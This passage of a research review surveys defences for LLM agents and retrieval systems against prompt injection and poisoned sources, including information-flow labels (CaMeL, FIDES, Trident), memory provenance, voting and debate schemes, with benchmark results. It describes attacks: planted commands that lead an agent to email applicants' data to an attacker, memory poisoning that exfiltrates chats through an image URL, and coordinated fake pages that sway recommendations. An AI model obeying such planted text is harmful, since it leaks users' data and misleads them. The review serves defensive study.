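CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, is one of two 2025 designs that set the pattern for this work. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short Python program to carry it out. A second, "quarantined" model reads the untrusted text but has no tools (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). The software runs the program, tracks which sources each value depends on, and checks a policy before each tool call. An email can change a value in the program or select an existing branch, but it can't add a step, even if nobody has trained the model to ignore embedded commands.

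*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that lets the model choose its next action after each result, as ordinary agents do. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it and shows the model only a placeholder. The model can pass the placeholder to another tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about the hidden text. It can also restrict the answer to yes or no, for instance when asking whether an email contains a meeting request. A policy may let the agent act on such an answer, because a yes or no is unlikely to carry a command.

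On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policy checks on. The share of tasks completed without an attack varied by setting:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
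| FIDES, with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding the text recovered some of the performance lost to the checks in every area except travel, where the policy already let many tools run on untrusted data. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, raised FIDES's travel score to 68%. Some failures were intended, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

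*Trident* (2026) describes a newer design and reports a rerun of CaMeL and FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1. CaMeL stopped every attack and completed 42% of tasks when there was no attack. FIDES let through 0.1% of attacks and completed 26% of tasks. An undefended agent completed 83%, but 34% of attacks on it succeeded. The designers of a rival system ran this comparison, but it agrees with earlier results that agents with these guarantees complete far fewer ordinary tasks.

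The guarantees also fail if data loses its label as it passes between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants from a database. A command planted in the database reached the first two agents as untrusted data and had no effect. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its instructions to a third agent, which treated everything from the coordinator as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Passing untrusted values through a separate channel prevented this. In a wider test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and never with the separate channel.

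### Label creep

In an ordinary program, a branch's label stops applying once the branch ends. An agent that chooses its next step after every result has no such end point, because each decision may depend on everything it has read so far. Under strict rules, one untrusted email would make every later action untrusted, a problem security researchers call label creep, and the agent would soon be unable to do anything important.

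CaMeL and FIDES keep untrusted text away from the planning model, but some tasks require that text to shape the plan. In an example from *Trident*, a user's manager forwards a caterer's email containing an invoice and a few requests, and the user tells the agent to handle what the email asks for. The agent cannot plan this task before reading the email.

Trident divides the work among three models. One plans but never reads untrusted text, one reads the text but can't act, and one writes the permissions from the user's request before anyone opens the email. The planner can learn from the email only by asking questions with a fixed set of possible answers. The software charges each answer to a budget, measured in bits:

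charge = log₂(number of possible answers)

Saying whether the email contains an invoice takes 1 bit, and saying which of three known suppliers sent it takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. An account number doesn't come from a short list of possible answers, so it stays hidden, and the software takes the number from the company's own supplier records. The amount comes from the email, but the policy caps it at $5,000. An attacker could send the payment to the wrong known supplier or inflate the bill up to the cap, but couldn't add a new account.

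A second budget limits what the planner can learn from whether its actions succeed or fail. If the two budgets total *b* bits, the attacker can choose among at most 2^b courses of action. A computer-checked proof establishes this bound, but the bound is loose in practice. Typical runs used at least 19 bits for answers and 5 for feedback, which puts the bound at 2^24, or nearly 17 million, at the least. *Trident* credits its results to the hidden text, the permissions and the user's review, because the budgets in the main experiments were too large to have any effect.

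The designers built a benchmark called ReplanInject, in which 43 of 45 tasks leave part of the plan to the untrusted content. These are the results with GPT-4.1:

| Defence | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| CaMeL | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| FIDES | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| FIDES, with user approvals | 36.6% | 6.5% |
| Trident, with user approvals | 54.2% | 4.1% |

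In the last two rows, the simulated user approves every request. No attack on Trident succeeded when the user instead rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. Trident requested approval about once per run and cost roughly eight times as much as the undefended agent. Trident's lead also depends on the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it completed 64% of tasks under attack, while FIDES with approvals completed 75%.

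Relying on approvals is a weakness because people who see many requests stop reading them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the deepest open problem in this field as tasks in which an important action must depend on untrusted data. If a user asks an agent to do whatever an email says, no label can distinguish the sender's request from text an attacker added to it.

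### Paraphrase and hidden influence

Strict labels mark everything a model writes after reading an untrusted page, whether or not the page affected it. Software could label more selectively if it could detect which text the page actually influenced. In ordinary programs, trackers follow a value from one memory location to the next, but a language model summarises, translates and rewords what it reads. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a web page contains hidden instructions for a research agent to include a confidential patient note in its memo, reworded as polished analysis, so that a text search finds no exact phrase from the note. A page can also change which tool the agent calls without any of the page's words appearing in the call.

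The NeuroTaint system examines the log of a finished run. It compares the meaning of the agent's output with the meaning of each source, which can reveal a paraphrase. If it finds no match, it replaces a suspect source with neutral text and tests whether the agent would still take the same action. It also records where stored notes came from, so it can connect a page read on Monday with a report written on Thursday.

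On 400 scenarios, 92.1% of the flows that NeuroTaint flagged were real, and it found 93.5% of all the real ones. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. However, Cai and colleagues wrote the benchmark around the kinds of flow that NeuroTaint, their system, targets. The two systems also have different purposes, since FIDES is meant to block actions in advance, while NeuroTaint explains them afterwards and can't undo them if, for example, the agent has already sent an email.

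Tracking by meaning also lacks the guarantee that strict labels offer. *SafeFlow* (2026) reports a system that traces influence this way across several agents. When attackers hid where their text came from, split it between agents or disguised its target, 21% to 25% of attacks succeeded.

### Memory that outlasts the page

Labels matter most when an agent saves notes, because a note can remain after any record of its source is gone. A flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app let a malicious web page or document plant an instruction in the app's saved memories. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the app then sent all the user's later conversations to the attacker by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the text.

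SPA stores each result with its label and shows later planners only a description of it. If an agent saves a forged invoice on Monday and the user says "pay the invoice we discussed" on Tuesday, the account number is still untrusted when the software retrieves it. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) proposes a similar rule that outside text can describe the world but can't authorise an action unless the user endorses it. An attacker gains nothing by planting more copies, because the rule doesn't depend on the number of copies.

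Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, measured the drawbacks of this protection. Six models each acted as an office assistant over 60 simulated sessions, handling details such as suppliers' bank accounts. Outside documents contained 150 planted items per model, such as a false account number. Motwani compared three conditions. The first had no defence. In the second, each memory had a label showing whether it was trusted, but the model could ignore the label. In the third, the software enforced the labels by requiring the user's confirmation before an action could use an untrusted detail.

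| Model | Planted items that succeeded: no defence / labels shown / labels enforced | Requests completed correctly without asking the user, no attacker: no defence / labels shown / labels enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% / 67% / 5% | 100% / 93% / 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% / 0% / 0% | 100% / 75% / 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% / 1% / 0% | 95% / 82% / 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% / 15% / 0% | 98% / 90% / 86% |
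| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% / 0% / 0% | 100% / 70% / 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% / 1% / 0% | 89% / 75% / 86% |

Showing the labels was almost enough for four of the models. Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never acted on an untrusted memory when they had no other information, whereas Llama did so in 347 of 349 cases. A company that changes models may not know how the new one will treat untrusted memories, which is a good argument for enforcement. The remaining 5% for Llama came from a simulated user who approved one bad request in ten. The figure rose to 15% when the user approved half of them.

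Every model ended at 86% under enforcement because of how Motwani built the workload. Each honest fact from outside required one exchange with the user the first time an action needed it, and 15 of the 105 requests were such first uses. After that, the software treated the fact as the user's own statement. The number of exchanges therefore grows with the number of outside facts an agent relies on, not with the number of requests.

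The defence also lost information. Untrusted memories expired after 20 sessions, and the right detail was missing in 1% to 7% of requests, although three of the models had failed to save some details even without a defence. When the software only showed the labels, it also merged notes on the same topic and gave the merged note the lowest trust level among them, so a user's answer could become untrusted and expire. In that condition, more than half of Gemini's questions were about details the user had already supplied.

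Labels made repair much easier. When Motwani withdrew the malicious documents at the end, every planted item disappeared from the labelled memories. Without labels, 67% to 93% of the planted items the agent had saved remained, because its notes didn't record their sources. Motwani did not measure how many legitimate notes the repair removed.

The planted texts were simple and didn't adapt to the defence, and the simulated user always knew the right answer. A real user might check the account number against the same fraudulent email. Some facts also have no trusted source. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) examines that case for systems that rank memories by provenance, where the ranking can exclude the evidence needed to answer a question.

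### Tracing a bad answer to its passages

When a RAG system gives a false answer, its operator knows which passages the model received but not which of them caused the error. A method called RAGForensics starts from an answer someone doubts and uses a language model to check the passages against it. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, which can run before the model answers.

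For each word in a passage, TRACE calculates how much a tiny change in that word's embedding would alter the chance that the model begins its reply with "Yes, the answer is:". If the same influential words recur in several passages, TRACE tests them again and raises an alert if the pattern persists. The recurring words are often the attacker's false answer.

Chen and colleagues tested both methods on the five-passage PoisonedRAG attack with three small models. TRACE caught 95% to 100% of the poisoned questions, depending on the model and dataset, and RAGForensics caught 85% to 99%. That comparison used a sensitive setting for TRACE. With a more balanced setting, it caught 88% and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions. When clean passages agreed strongly on the right answer, false alarms rose to 39%. TRACE detects passages that push the model towards the same answer. Accurate sources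 also do this, and a single planted passage might not trigger TRACE at all.

### When the untrusted answer is what the user wanted

Origin labels can stop a stranger's page from triggering a payment. Like OpenAI's confirmation checks, they help much less when a user wants to know which diving centre to book. Most of the useful evidence is reviews by strangers, so the software would correctly label the recommendation as untrusted, but the user would still want to read it.

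The designers of these systems acknowledge the gap. *Trident* states that it does not judge whether content is true or stop attacks that cause no tool call, such as a misleading summary. CaMeL's designers explicitly excluded such text-to-text harms from their goals, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. That paper warns that the danger grows as people act on more text from agents. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as inconsequential, and they did not count attacks that changed only the text of an answer as successes. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes a similar limit for browser agents. Hiding the untrusted parts of a page keeps commands from reaching the agent, but the page can still supply false values.

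Bad advice can also lead to a payment that passes every check. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) examines AP2, a protocol for purchases by agents. The researchers added one sentence to a page offering two products. One version of the sentence claimed that the cheaper product had been retired. With the most effective wording, a consumer assistant that fetched the page switched to the more expensive product in 11 of 13 trials, and in none of 12 without the sentence. The sample is small, but the difference is too large to be chance. A user who accepts the recommendation and signs for the purchase has properly authorised it.

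Supporters of provenance can reply that a defence doesn't have to solve every problem. It makes sense to protect actions first, and the results above show that labels protect them better than any filter or trained model discussed so far.

They can also extend the checks to the answers. FIDES's design allows this, and SPA already replaces anything its policy forbids with a redaction mark. But a policy that forbade untrusted text would redact the whole answer to a question about diving centres. A cap like Trident's limits the loss from a forged bill, but there is no obvious equivalent for a choice of hotel.

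Software could instead show the origin of each claim and let the reader decide. This is more promising, though it gives users back some of the work they wanted the agent to do. Giving the labels to the model may help less than Motwani's results suggest, because the careful models in her study responded to an untrusted account number by asking the user, who knew the right one. Someone who wants a recommendation doesn't know the answer. Usman also found that models hardly changed their decisions when he warned them about a biased selection of documents.

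### Who published a text and whether it is true

A digital signature can prove that a page came from a particular website and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the page is accurate. Thomas Germain published the hot-dog ranking on his own site, so a record of its origin would have been correct even though the championship didn't exist. A trusted label has the same limitation. If an employee mistypes an account number in the company's supplier records, the software will treat the wrong number as trusted.

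In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey 71 works on recording what agents do. They distinguish the evidence that supports a conclusion from the events that influenced it. For example, a false note in memory can cause an action without supporting any conclusion. They also found that few systems report any protection against tampering with the records.

A claim's origin is useful evidence about whether it is true. If the author of a ranking comes first in it, the reader has a reason to doubt it. If five pages copied one press release, an agent that knows this can count them as a single source. But origin labels alone don't determine how much weight each source should get.

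## The view that no single source should decide

An agent might be able to decide whether to believe a claim by comparing it with other sources, but not just by knowing where it came from. Some researchers assume that a few bad documents will get past any filter, so they want the agent's answer to depend on agreement between sources. A planted page would then do little harm as long as most of the other pages contradicted it.

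Relying on agreement between sources works only if the sources are independent of one another. Suppose a travel site is four times as likely to report that a diving centre has closed if it has closed than if it is still open. By Bayes' rule, one such report multiplies the odds of closure by 4, and three such reports from independent sites multiply them by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. If two of the sites copied the third, the three reports together multiply the odds by only 4, so an agent that counted them as independent would be far too confident that the centre had closed.

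### A vote among isolated passages

In an ordinary RAG system, the model reads all the retrieved passages together, so one planted passage can affect how it treats the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes RobustRAG to prevent this. The model answers the question separately for each passage, so a planted passage can change only the answer that comes from it, and software then combines the answers.

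For multiple-choice questions, the software takes a majority vote, and simple arithmetic shows how much tampering the vote can withstand. Suppose *a* passages lead to the right answer, *b* lead to its closest rival, and an attacker replaces *r* passages. In the worst case, every replaced passage had favoured the right answer and now favours the rival. The right answer then has *a* − *r* votes and the rival has *b* + *r*, so the right answer still wins if:

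a − r > b + r, which is the same as a − b > 2r

The right answer therefore survives if it led by more than twice the number of replaced passages, whatever the attacker writes in them.

Suppose a system retrieves ten passages. Seven lead to the right answer, one leads to a rival, and two contain nothing relevant, so the model abstains on them. The right answer leads by six votes, which is enough to survive two replacements but not three:

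| Passages replaced | Votes for the right answer | Votes for the rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1 | Right answer wins |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | Right answer wins |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | Right answer wins |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | Tie |

An attacker who can't choose which passages to replace may do less damage. If the three planted passages replaced both irrelevant passages and only one good one, the right answer would still win six votes to four. Xiang and colleagues allow for this by counting only the passages that remain after the attack. Among those, the right answer must lead by more than the number of planted passages.

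The rule protects whichever answer is ahead, so it would also protect a mistake that most honest sources share. It offers little protection when the system retrieves few passages. With five passages, the largest possible lead is five votes, so three replacements could overturn even a unanimous correct answer.

### RobustRAG in use

Most questions don't come with a list of options, and software can't easily match "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as votes for the same answer. RobustRAG has two ways of handling free-text answers. In the keyword version, software extracts the keywords from each separate answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and discards the rare ones. The model then answers the question again using only the remaining keywords.

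By default, a keyword has to appear in three answers or in a fifth of the answers that weren't abstentions, whichever is fewer. If eight passages produce an answer, a keyword needs to appear in at least two, so one planted passage can't introduce a new keyword. If only five produce an answer, one appearance is enough, so one planted passage can.

The decoding version builds the answer one token at a time. At each step, the model predicts the next token from each passage separately, and the software adds up the probabilities. Each passage can add at most 1 to a token's total. For long answers, if the top two tokens have nearly equal totals, the software uses the token that the model would have produced without any passages.

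Xiang and colleagues tested both versions on small samples of questions, each with ten passages from Google Search, one of them planted. For each question, they checked whether they could prove that the system would answer correctly whatever the planted passage contained. They could for 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions, depending on the model, but for only 26% to 38% of questions with short free-text answers.

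Those figures are guaranteed minimums, and the system did much better against actual attacks. When the small model Mistral-7B answered questions about recent news, a single PoisonedRAG passage succeeded 80% of the time against ordinary RAG and 15% against the keyword version. Without an attack, the keyword version answered 71% of these questions correctly and ordinary RAG 69%. Across the tasks timed, RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG.

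The models date from 2023, and a single passage could answer each question. A model that reads each passage in isolation can't combine facts from different passages, which many research tasks require.

Counting keywords also discards much of what the passages contain. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the isolated answers only to choose which documents to trust. A small model compares every pair of answers and marks the contradictions. Software then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. It breaks ties by choosing the set with higher-ranked documents. The main model then reads the chosen documents in full.

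If the contradiction checker were perfect, this method would keep exactly the honest documents whenever they were in the majority. If the checker makes some mistakes, the proof covers attacks on at most a fifth of the documents, and its guarantee is strong only when there are many documents. Preferring higher-ranked documents also assumes that attackers find it hard to reach the top of the search results. That is doubtful for shopping questions, where Luo and Chen found that more than half of the top-ranked pages were user-generated.

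Researchers are still developing provable methods. *PRA-RAG* (2026) combines samples of the retrieved passages, and *RAGSentinel* (2026) compares its own certified consensus method with RobustRAG. But *TriShieldRAG* (2026), which includes a voting stage, states that all such rules get worse once corrupted passages become the majority.

An attacker doesn't need to control much of a collection to reach that point, because the retriever gathers the planted passages together. Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, wrote three passages per question that supported the same false answer in different words. All three reached the top five for 53% of the questions attacked, and at least one did for 94%. They then tested versions of RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG, which performed almost identically:

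| Planted passages among the five | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 3 | 59% |

On questions where at least one planted passage got through, the attack succeeded 51% of the time with these defences and 58% without them. The defences also cut accuracy on clean questions from 33% to 22%. The low starting accuracy probably worsened these results, since a vote can't protect a right answer that was never clearly ahead. Even so, the experiment shows that a consensus rule offers little protection when the attacker wrote two or three of the five passages.

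### A debate between documents

A vote also works badly when a question has several right answers. Someone who asks when Michael Jordan was born might mean the basketball player, born in 1963, or the professor, born in 1956. Accurate documents about the two men give different years, so a vote may discard a correct answer.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain MADAM-RAG, in which copies of a model debate the documents. Each copy, or agent, reads one document and answers from it alone. Another copy, the aggregator, compares the answers and writes a combined answer with an explanation. The agents read this and can revise their own answers. This repeats for up to three rounds, stopping early if no agent changes its answer. In the example, the aggregator keeps both 1963 and 1956, since they belong to different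 people, and rejects a false document that gives 1998.

The researchers used three sets of questions. FaithEval contains documents with subtle errors, and AmbigDocs contains ambiguous names with several valid answers. They built RAMDocs themselves to combine ambiguity, false documents and irrelevant ones, with an average of 5.5 documents per question. An answer counted as correct only if it included every right answer and no wrong one. The table compares MADAM-RAG with giving the same model all the documents at once:

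| Model and method | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, all documents at once | 27.3% | 54.2% | 32.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MADAM-RAG | 43.1% | 58.2% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, all documents at once | 38.5% | 41.2% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, MADAM-RAG | 57.7% | 52.7% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, all documents at once | 21.0% | 51.5% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, MADAM-RAG | 38.5% | 63.0% | 28.0% |

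MADAM-RAG was better in every case, but the gains on RAMDocs, the most realistic of the three datasets, were only 2 to 6 points. Its accuracy also fell as the researchers added more false documents, though it stayed above that of the other methods.

Debate may account for the smaller part of MADAM-RAG's improvement. With Llama 3.3 on FaithEval, the rounds after the first added 5.3 of the 15.8 points gained in accuracy. The rest came from having agents read the documents separately and an aggregator compare their answers. Wang and colleagues didn't compare MADAM-RAG with a plain vote among the agents, so we can't tell from their results whether debate works better than voting.

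### When debate spreads the error

Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*. Three copies of a model answered each question, after one, two or all three of them had read a passage that supported a wrong answer. The copies either debated for at least three turns or never communicated, in which case software took the majority answer. The researchers tested three open models on common-sense, factual and moral questions, using passages that reliably misled a single model.

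When one agent was misinformed, debate was never significantly better than the silent vote, and on the moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse for all three models. Two agents who had read nothing false would normally outvote the third, but in a debate the third could persuade them.

With two or three misinformed agents, debate usually did better, by up to 24 points when the agents voted at the end and up to 29 when the last speaker's answer was final. When every agent had read the false passage, the recovery must have come from the model's prior knowledge. Those debates still ended 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had read nothing.

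Other agents adopted a misinformed agent's answer no more often than that of any other peer who disagreed, but misinformed agents disagreed much more often. Peers adopted the false answer in 24% to 62% of cases when the misinformed agent spoke last, and in at most 17% when it spoke first.

Debate also used more tokens, 10,000 to 50,000 per question compared with at most 4,800 for the vote. A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable added far fewer. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning recovered up to 18 points with voting and up to 28 with the last speaker deciding, and it caused no significant loss when the passage was true. Usman's warning about biased selection barely helped, and Luo and Chen's made several models easier to fool. Becker and colleagues' warning may have worked better because they asked questions the models could often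 answer unaided, so a model that distrusted the passage could use what it already knew.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Amplifies Risk*, show how far a debate can depart from the evidence. They used 100 cases where web sources mixed safe and hazardous advice, and kept the evidence the same while varying the five agents who discussed it. In some versions, most of the agents argued for the hazardous advice. In others, one agent arguing for it had a title such as "Senior Systems Architect", or the agents arguing for it spoke with great certainty. A final model, the arbiter, read the discussion and chose what to recommend.

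Single models reliably rejected the hazardous advice. After a debate, the rate at which the arbiter adopted it rose from 0% to as much as 100%, depending on the model and the social pressure. This shows that an arbiter can treat repetition and status as evidence even when it has the documents. The researchers assigned the agents their positions, so the result doesn't show how often such majorities would form on their own.

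The proposed remedy makes the arbiter decide from the documents before it sees the debate. Software then removes names, titles and expressions of certainty from the transcript, and the arbiter may change its decision only if the debate reveals safe evidence it had overlooked. This cut adoption of the hazardous advice to 2% or less. It also leaves the debate very little influence on the decision, and in these cases a model working alone had been right anyway.

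These experiments favour a plain vote when only a minority of the documents are bad and the question has one answer. Debate helps when several answers are valid, or when most of the agents have read something false that the model has the knowledge to reject. An agent usually can't tell which situation it is in.

Chen, Tsai and Peng (2025), in *Exploring Health Misinformation Detection with Multi-Agent Debate*, offer a compromise for checking health claims, which is to vote first and debate only if the articles disagree. A model scores each relevant article from 0 to 6 by how many features of a scientific paper it has, such as a description of the experiment and a discussion of limitations. These scores are the weights in the vote:

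agreement = (total weight of supporting articles − total weight of opposing articles) ÷ total weight of all articles

Suppose three articles with weights 6, 5 and 4 support a claim and one with weight 3 opposes it. The agreement is (15 − 3) ÷ 18 = 0.67, just under the threshold of 0.7, so the system holds a debate. Adding the debate stage raised the F1 score by 3.1 points on one dataset and 8.1 on another, but lowered it by 2.4 on a third. Articles also get more weight for having the form of a scientific paper, which a forger can imitate.

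### Requiring corroboration before acting

An operator can also ask a single agent to look for corroboration, without any voting software. Zendel and colleagues tried this against their fabricated-hazard attack, in which fake reviews accuse established businesses of endangering customers. In a short addition to the system prompt, they told the agent to treat a safety claim as unverified if only a small minority of sources made it, or if the accounts making it were similar in wording, timing or story. The agent could mention an unverified claim, but it couldn't rule out a business on that basis without independent support from outside that group of accounts.

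The attack's success rate fell from 68.4% to 3.6% across 450 recommendations for jeep tours, taxi drivers and historical tours:

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 64.7% | 0.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.7% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 88.0% | 8.7% |

The agents still mentioned the hazard in 98% of their answers, but they ruled out a legitimate business in only 4%, compared with 91% before. The instruction therefore changed how the agents used the reviews, but did not make the agents ignore them.

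This seems to conflict with Luo and Chen's finding that models became easier to fool when told to prefer claims backed by several sources. But they had put their fake brand on three of the ten pages, so it appeared to have several sources. Zendel and colleagues told agents to be suspicious of accounts that resembled one another, an instruction written for the specific step that their attack exploited. Their attacker also reused the same reviews and did not try to get round the new instruction. An attacker who knew about it could spread the accusation across more sites and vary the wording, but the researchers did not test this.

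The rule also delays the agent's response to genuine warnings. If one diver reports that a centre's air tanks are faulty, the agent will keep recommending the centre until someone else reports the problem. The user will still see the warning, marked as unverified, which is reasonable if they are choosing between tours themselves. It is less reasonable if the agent books automatically and nobody reads the warning, because ignoring a real hazard could be fatal, while avoiding a safe centre does the user little harm when there are good alternatives.

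A second review isn't always the best check either. If the claim is that a centre's certification has lapsed, the certifying body's register would be better evidence than ten more reviews. An agent that can search could check the register before deciding, but the instruction only requires it to weigh the sources it already has.

### Balancing one-sided evidence

Agreement between sources is no protection when every source is accurate and they all take the same side. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, call the deliberate version of this stance poisoning. They took 210 disputed public questions and added factually correct documents that argued for only one side. To measure the effect, a separate model marked each answer as supporting (+1), neutral (0) or opposing (−1), and the researchers took the average:

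stance score = (supporting answers − opposing answers) ÷ all answers with a readable stance

If five of ten answers support the proposals, two oppose them and three are neutral, the score is (5 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.3. When the added documents made up an average of 19% of the debate material on each topic, the answers of all four models tested moved towards the attacker's side. The shift grew as the share of added documents increased.

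The defence sets a quota for each stance. A small classifier labels each retrieved document as supporting, opposing or neutral, and software passes two supporting documents, two opposing ones and one neutral one to the main model, with an instruction to avoid bias. The instruction alone couldn't supply arguments from a missing side. Across four levels of poisoning in each direction, the full method brought the average stance closer to zero by 0.106 to 0.350 on a scale from −1 to +1. The improvement was statistically significant at the three higher levels. The classifier adds little time because it doesn't require another call to the main model.

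The stance score is less informative about individual answers. A system that gave five one-sided answers in favour and five against would score zero, the same as one that gave ten balanced answers. The quota applies to each question separately, but it can't fill a place if the retriever found no document for that side.

Balancing the sources can also mislead. Yang and colleagues tested only questions with real arguments on both sides and no accepted answer. If someone asks whether smoking causes lung cancer, two documents on each side would make a settled question look open. If a retriever finds 18 documents that support a conclusion and 2 that oppose it, the quota raises the opposing share from 10% of the documents found to 40% of those the model reads, with nothing to indicate the change.

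An attacker could exploit the quota. If almost nobody has published an argument against a well-supported claim, two planted documents would fill both of the places reserved for opposing documents. Without the quota, they would have to compete with everything else the retriever found. The operator therefore needs a way to decide which questions are open before applying the quota, and that decision can't depend only on whether opposing documents exist.

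Many questions also have more than two sides, such as which of eight hotels to choose or how to reform a tax.

### Whether the sources are independent

All of these methods count sources in some way, so they fail if the sources only look separate. The simplest case is copying, as when many sites carry one press release. Removing near-identical text helps with that, but not with rewritten copies. The passages Li and colleagues planted made the same claim in different words, which is enough to get past duplicate filters.

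One person can also write under many names. Review sites faced this problem before AI agents existed, and Zendel and colleagues describe how the sites learned to use evidence beyond the text. On Yelp, for example, researchers found that account behaviour identified suspicious reviews much better than language did. Useful signs include several accounts reviewing the same businesses within a short period. An agent reading a page usually sees a username, a date and some text, but not the account histories, which the site holds. Sites could share a measure of how independent the accounts are, but until they do, an agent told to check whether accounts are related has little evidence to go on.

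The readers may not be independent either. RobustRAG isolates the passages from one another, but the same model reads them all, and MADAM-RAG's agents are all copies of one model. A misconception in that model could affect every vote. Using different models may help less than it seems. Becker and colleagues had three models from different companies each write false passages and then read all three sets. On moral questions, the passages written by OpenAI's GPT-OSS lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3, GPT-OSS and GLM-4.7 by 33, 41 and 55 points, although the researchers didn't report whether the three models went wrong on the same questions.

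Attackers can also manufacture agreement. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, after the Chinese television exposé of fake reviews involving an invented fitness tracker, Apollo-9. They built a searchable collection of about 72,000 real web pages and added 770 pages promoting fictitious brands. The number of added pages and the false claims stayed the same across three levels, but the presentation became more convincing at each. At the lowest level, a personal post simply asserted the claim. At the middle level, the claim appeared inside a natural-looking guide or ranking. At the highest level, pages backed it with ratings, certifications, reports and user feedback that seemed to confirm one another.

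Ten agents searched this collection and chose which pages to open. The table gives results for five of them, counting only the runs in which the agent came across a fake brand. An agent was fooled if its final answer presented the brand favourably:

| Agent | Fooled by plain claim | Fooled by apparent corroboration | Plain claim, with warning | Apparent corroboration, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
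| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 51.6% | 17.2% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 46.8% | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% | 35.9% | 10.9% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 26.6% | 31.7% | 25.0% | 23.4% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 59.7% | 69.4% | 35.5% | 60.3% |

Without a warning, apparent corroboration fooled eight of the ten agents more often than the plain claim did. The agents also became worse at recognising bad evidence. Another model graded this ability from 0 to 2, and the average fell from 1.02 for plain claims to 0.33 for apparently corroborated ones. Bi and colleagues call this effect the corroboration trap.

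Warning agents that the web might contain manipulated material made them check more. The share that searched for independent evidence about the brand and then opened a genuine page they hadn't seen rose from about 2% to 17%. Warned agents were fooled 29% of the time by plain claims and 39% by apparent corroboration, but the share that checked was the same at every level, so less checking doesn't explain the difference. Warned agents accepted a fake brand and then checked it in only 23 runs. They dropped the brand in 17 of them, but 23 runs are too few to measure reliably how often checking works.

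Planted documents that support one another on a false claim can also mislead systems designed to compare sources. *Cordon-MAS* (2026), which audits claims across documents, includes a test of this case. The documents' agreement raises the claim's apparent support and lowers its risk score.

Some defences therefore treat unusually close agreement as a warning sign. Like TrustRAG, *GuardRAG* (2026) discards groups of suspiciously similar passages, after removing duplicates. Li and colleagues' method, CoordGuard, looks for passages that closely match both the question and one another. When it always removed the most suspicious group, the attack's success rate fell from 58% to 17%, but accuracy on clean questions fell from 33% to 19%. A more cautious setting kept accuracy at 32%, but 33% of attacks succeeded.

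Accuracy falls because genuine passages about the same fact also resemble one another. When CoordGuard always removed a group, it discarded passages for about 90% of the clean questions, often including passages that agreed because they were correct.

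## Do retrieved documents change an agent's values or only its answers?

Documents can mislead an agent about facts, and they can also change its apparent values, meaning the moral, political or safety stance it shows in its answers and choices. Researchers disagree about how to explain these changes. Some think that reading can change an agent's outlook and so affect its later decisions. Others think that the agent's dispositions stay as training left them, and that the model is reporting its sources, adopting the viewpoint the user seems to want, or varying from one run to the next.

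Whether a document changes an agent's values or only its answers matters to anyone who uses the agent for long tasks. Users can allow for an essay that affects only what the agent says about the essay's subject, as they do with any summary. But if the effect is wider, an agent that read a political essay in the morning might screen job applicants differently in the afternoon, and its users probably wouldn't think to check the essay.

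### What a shift in answers measures

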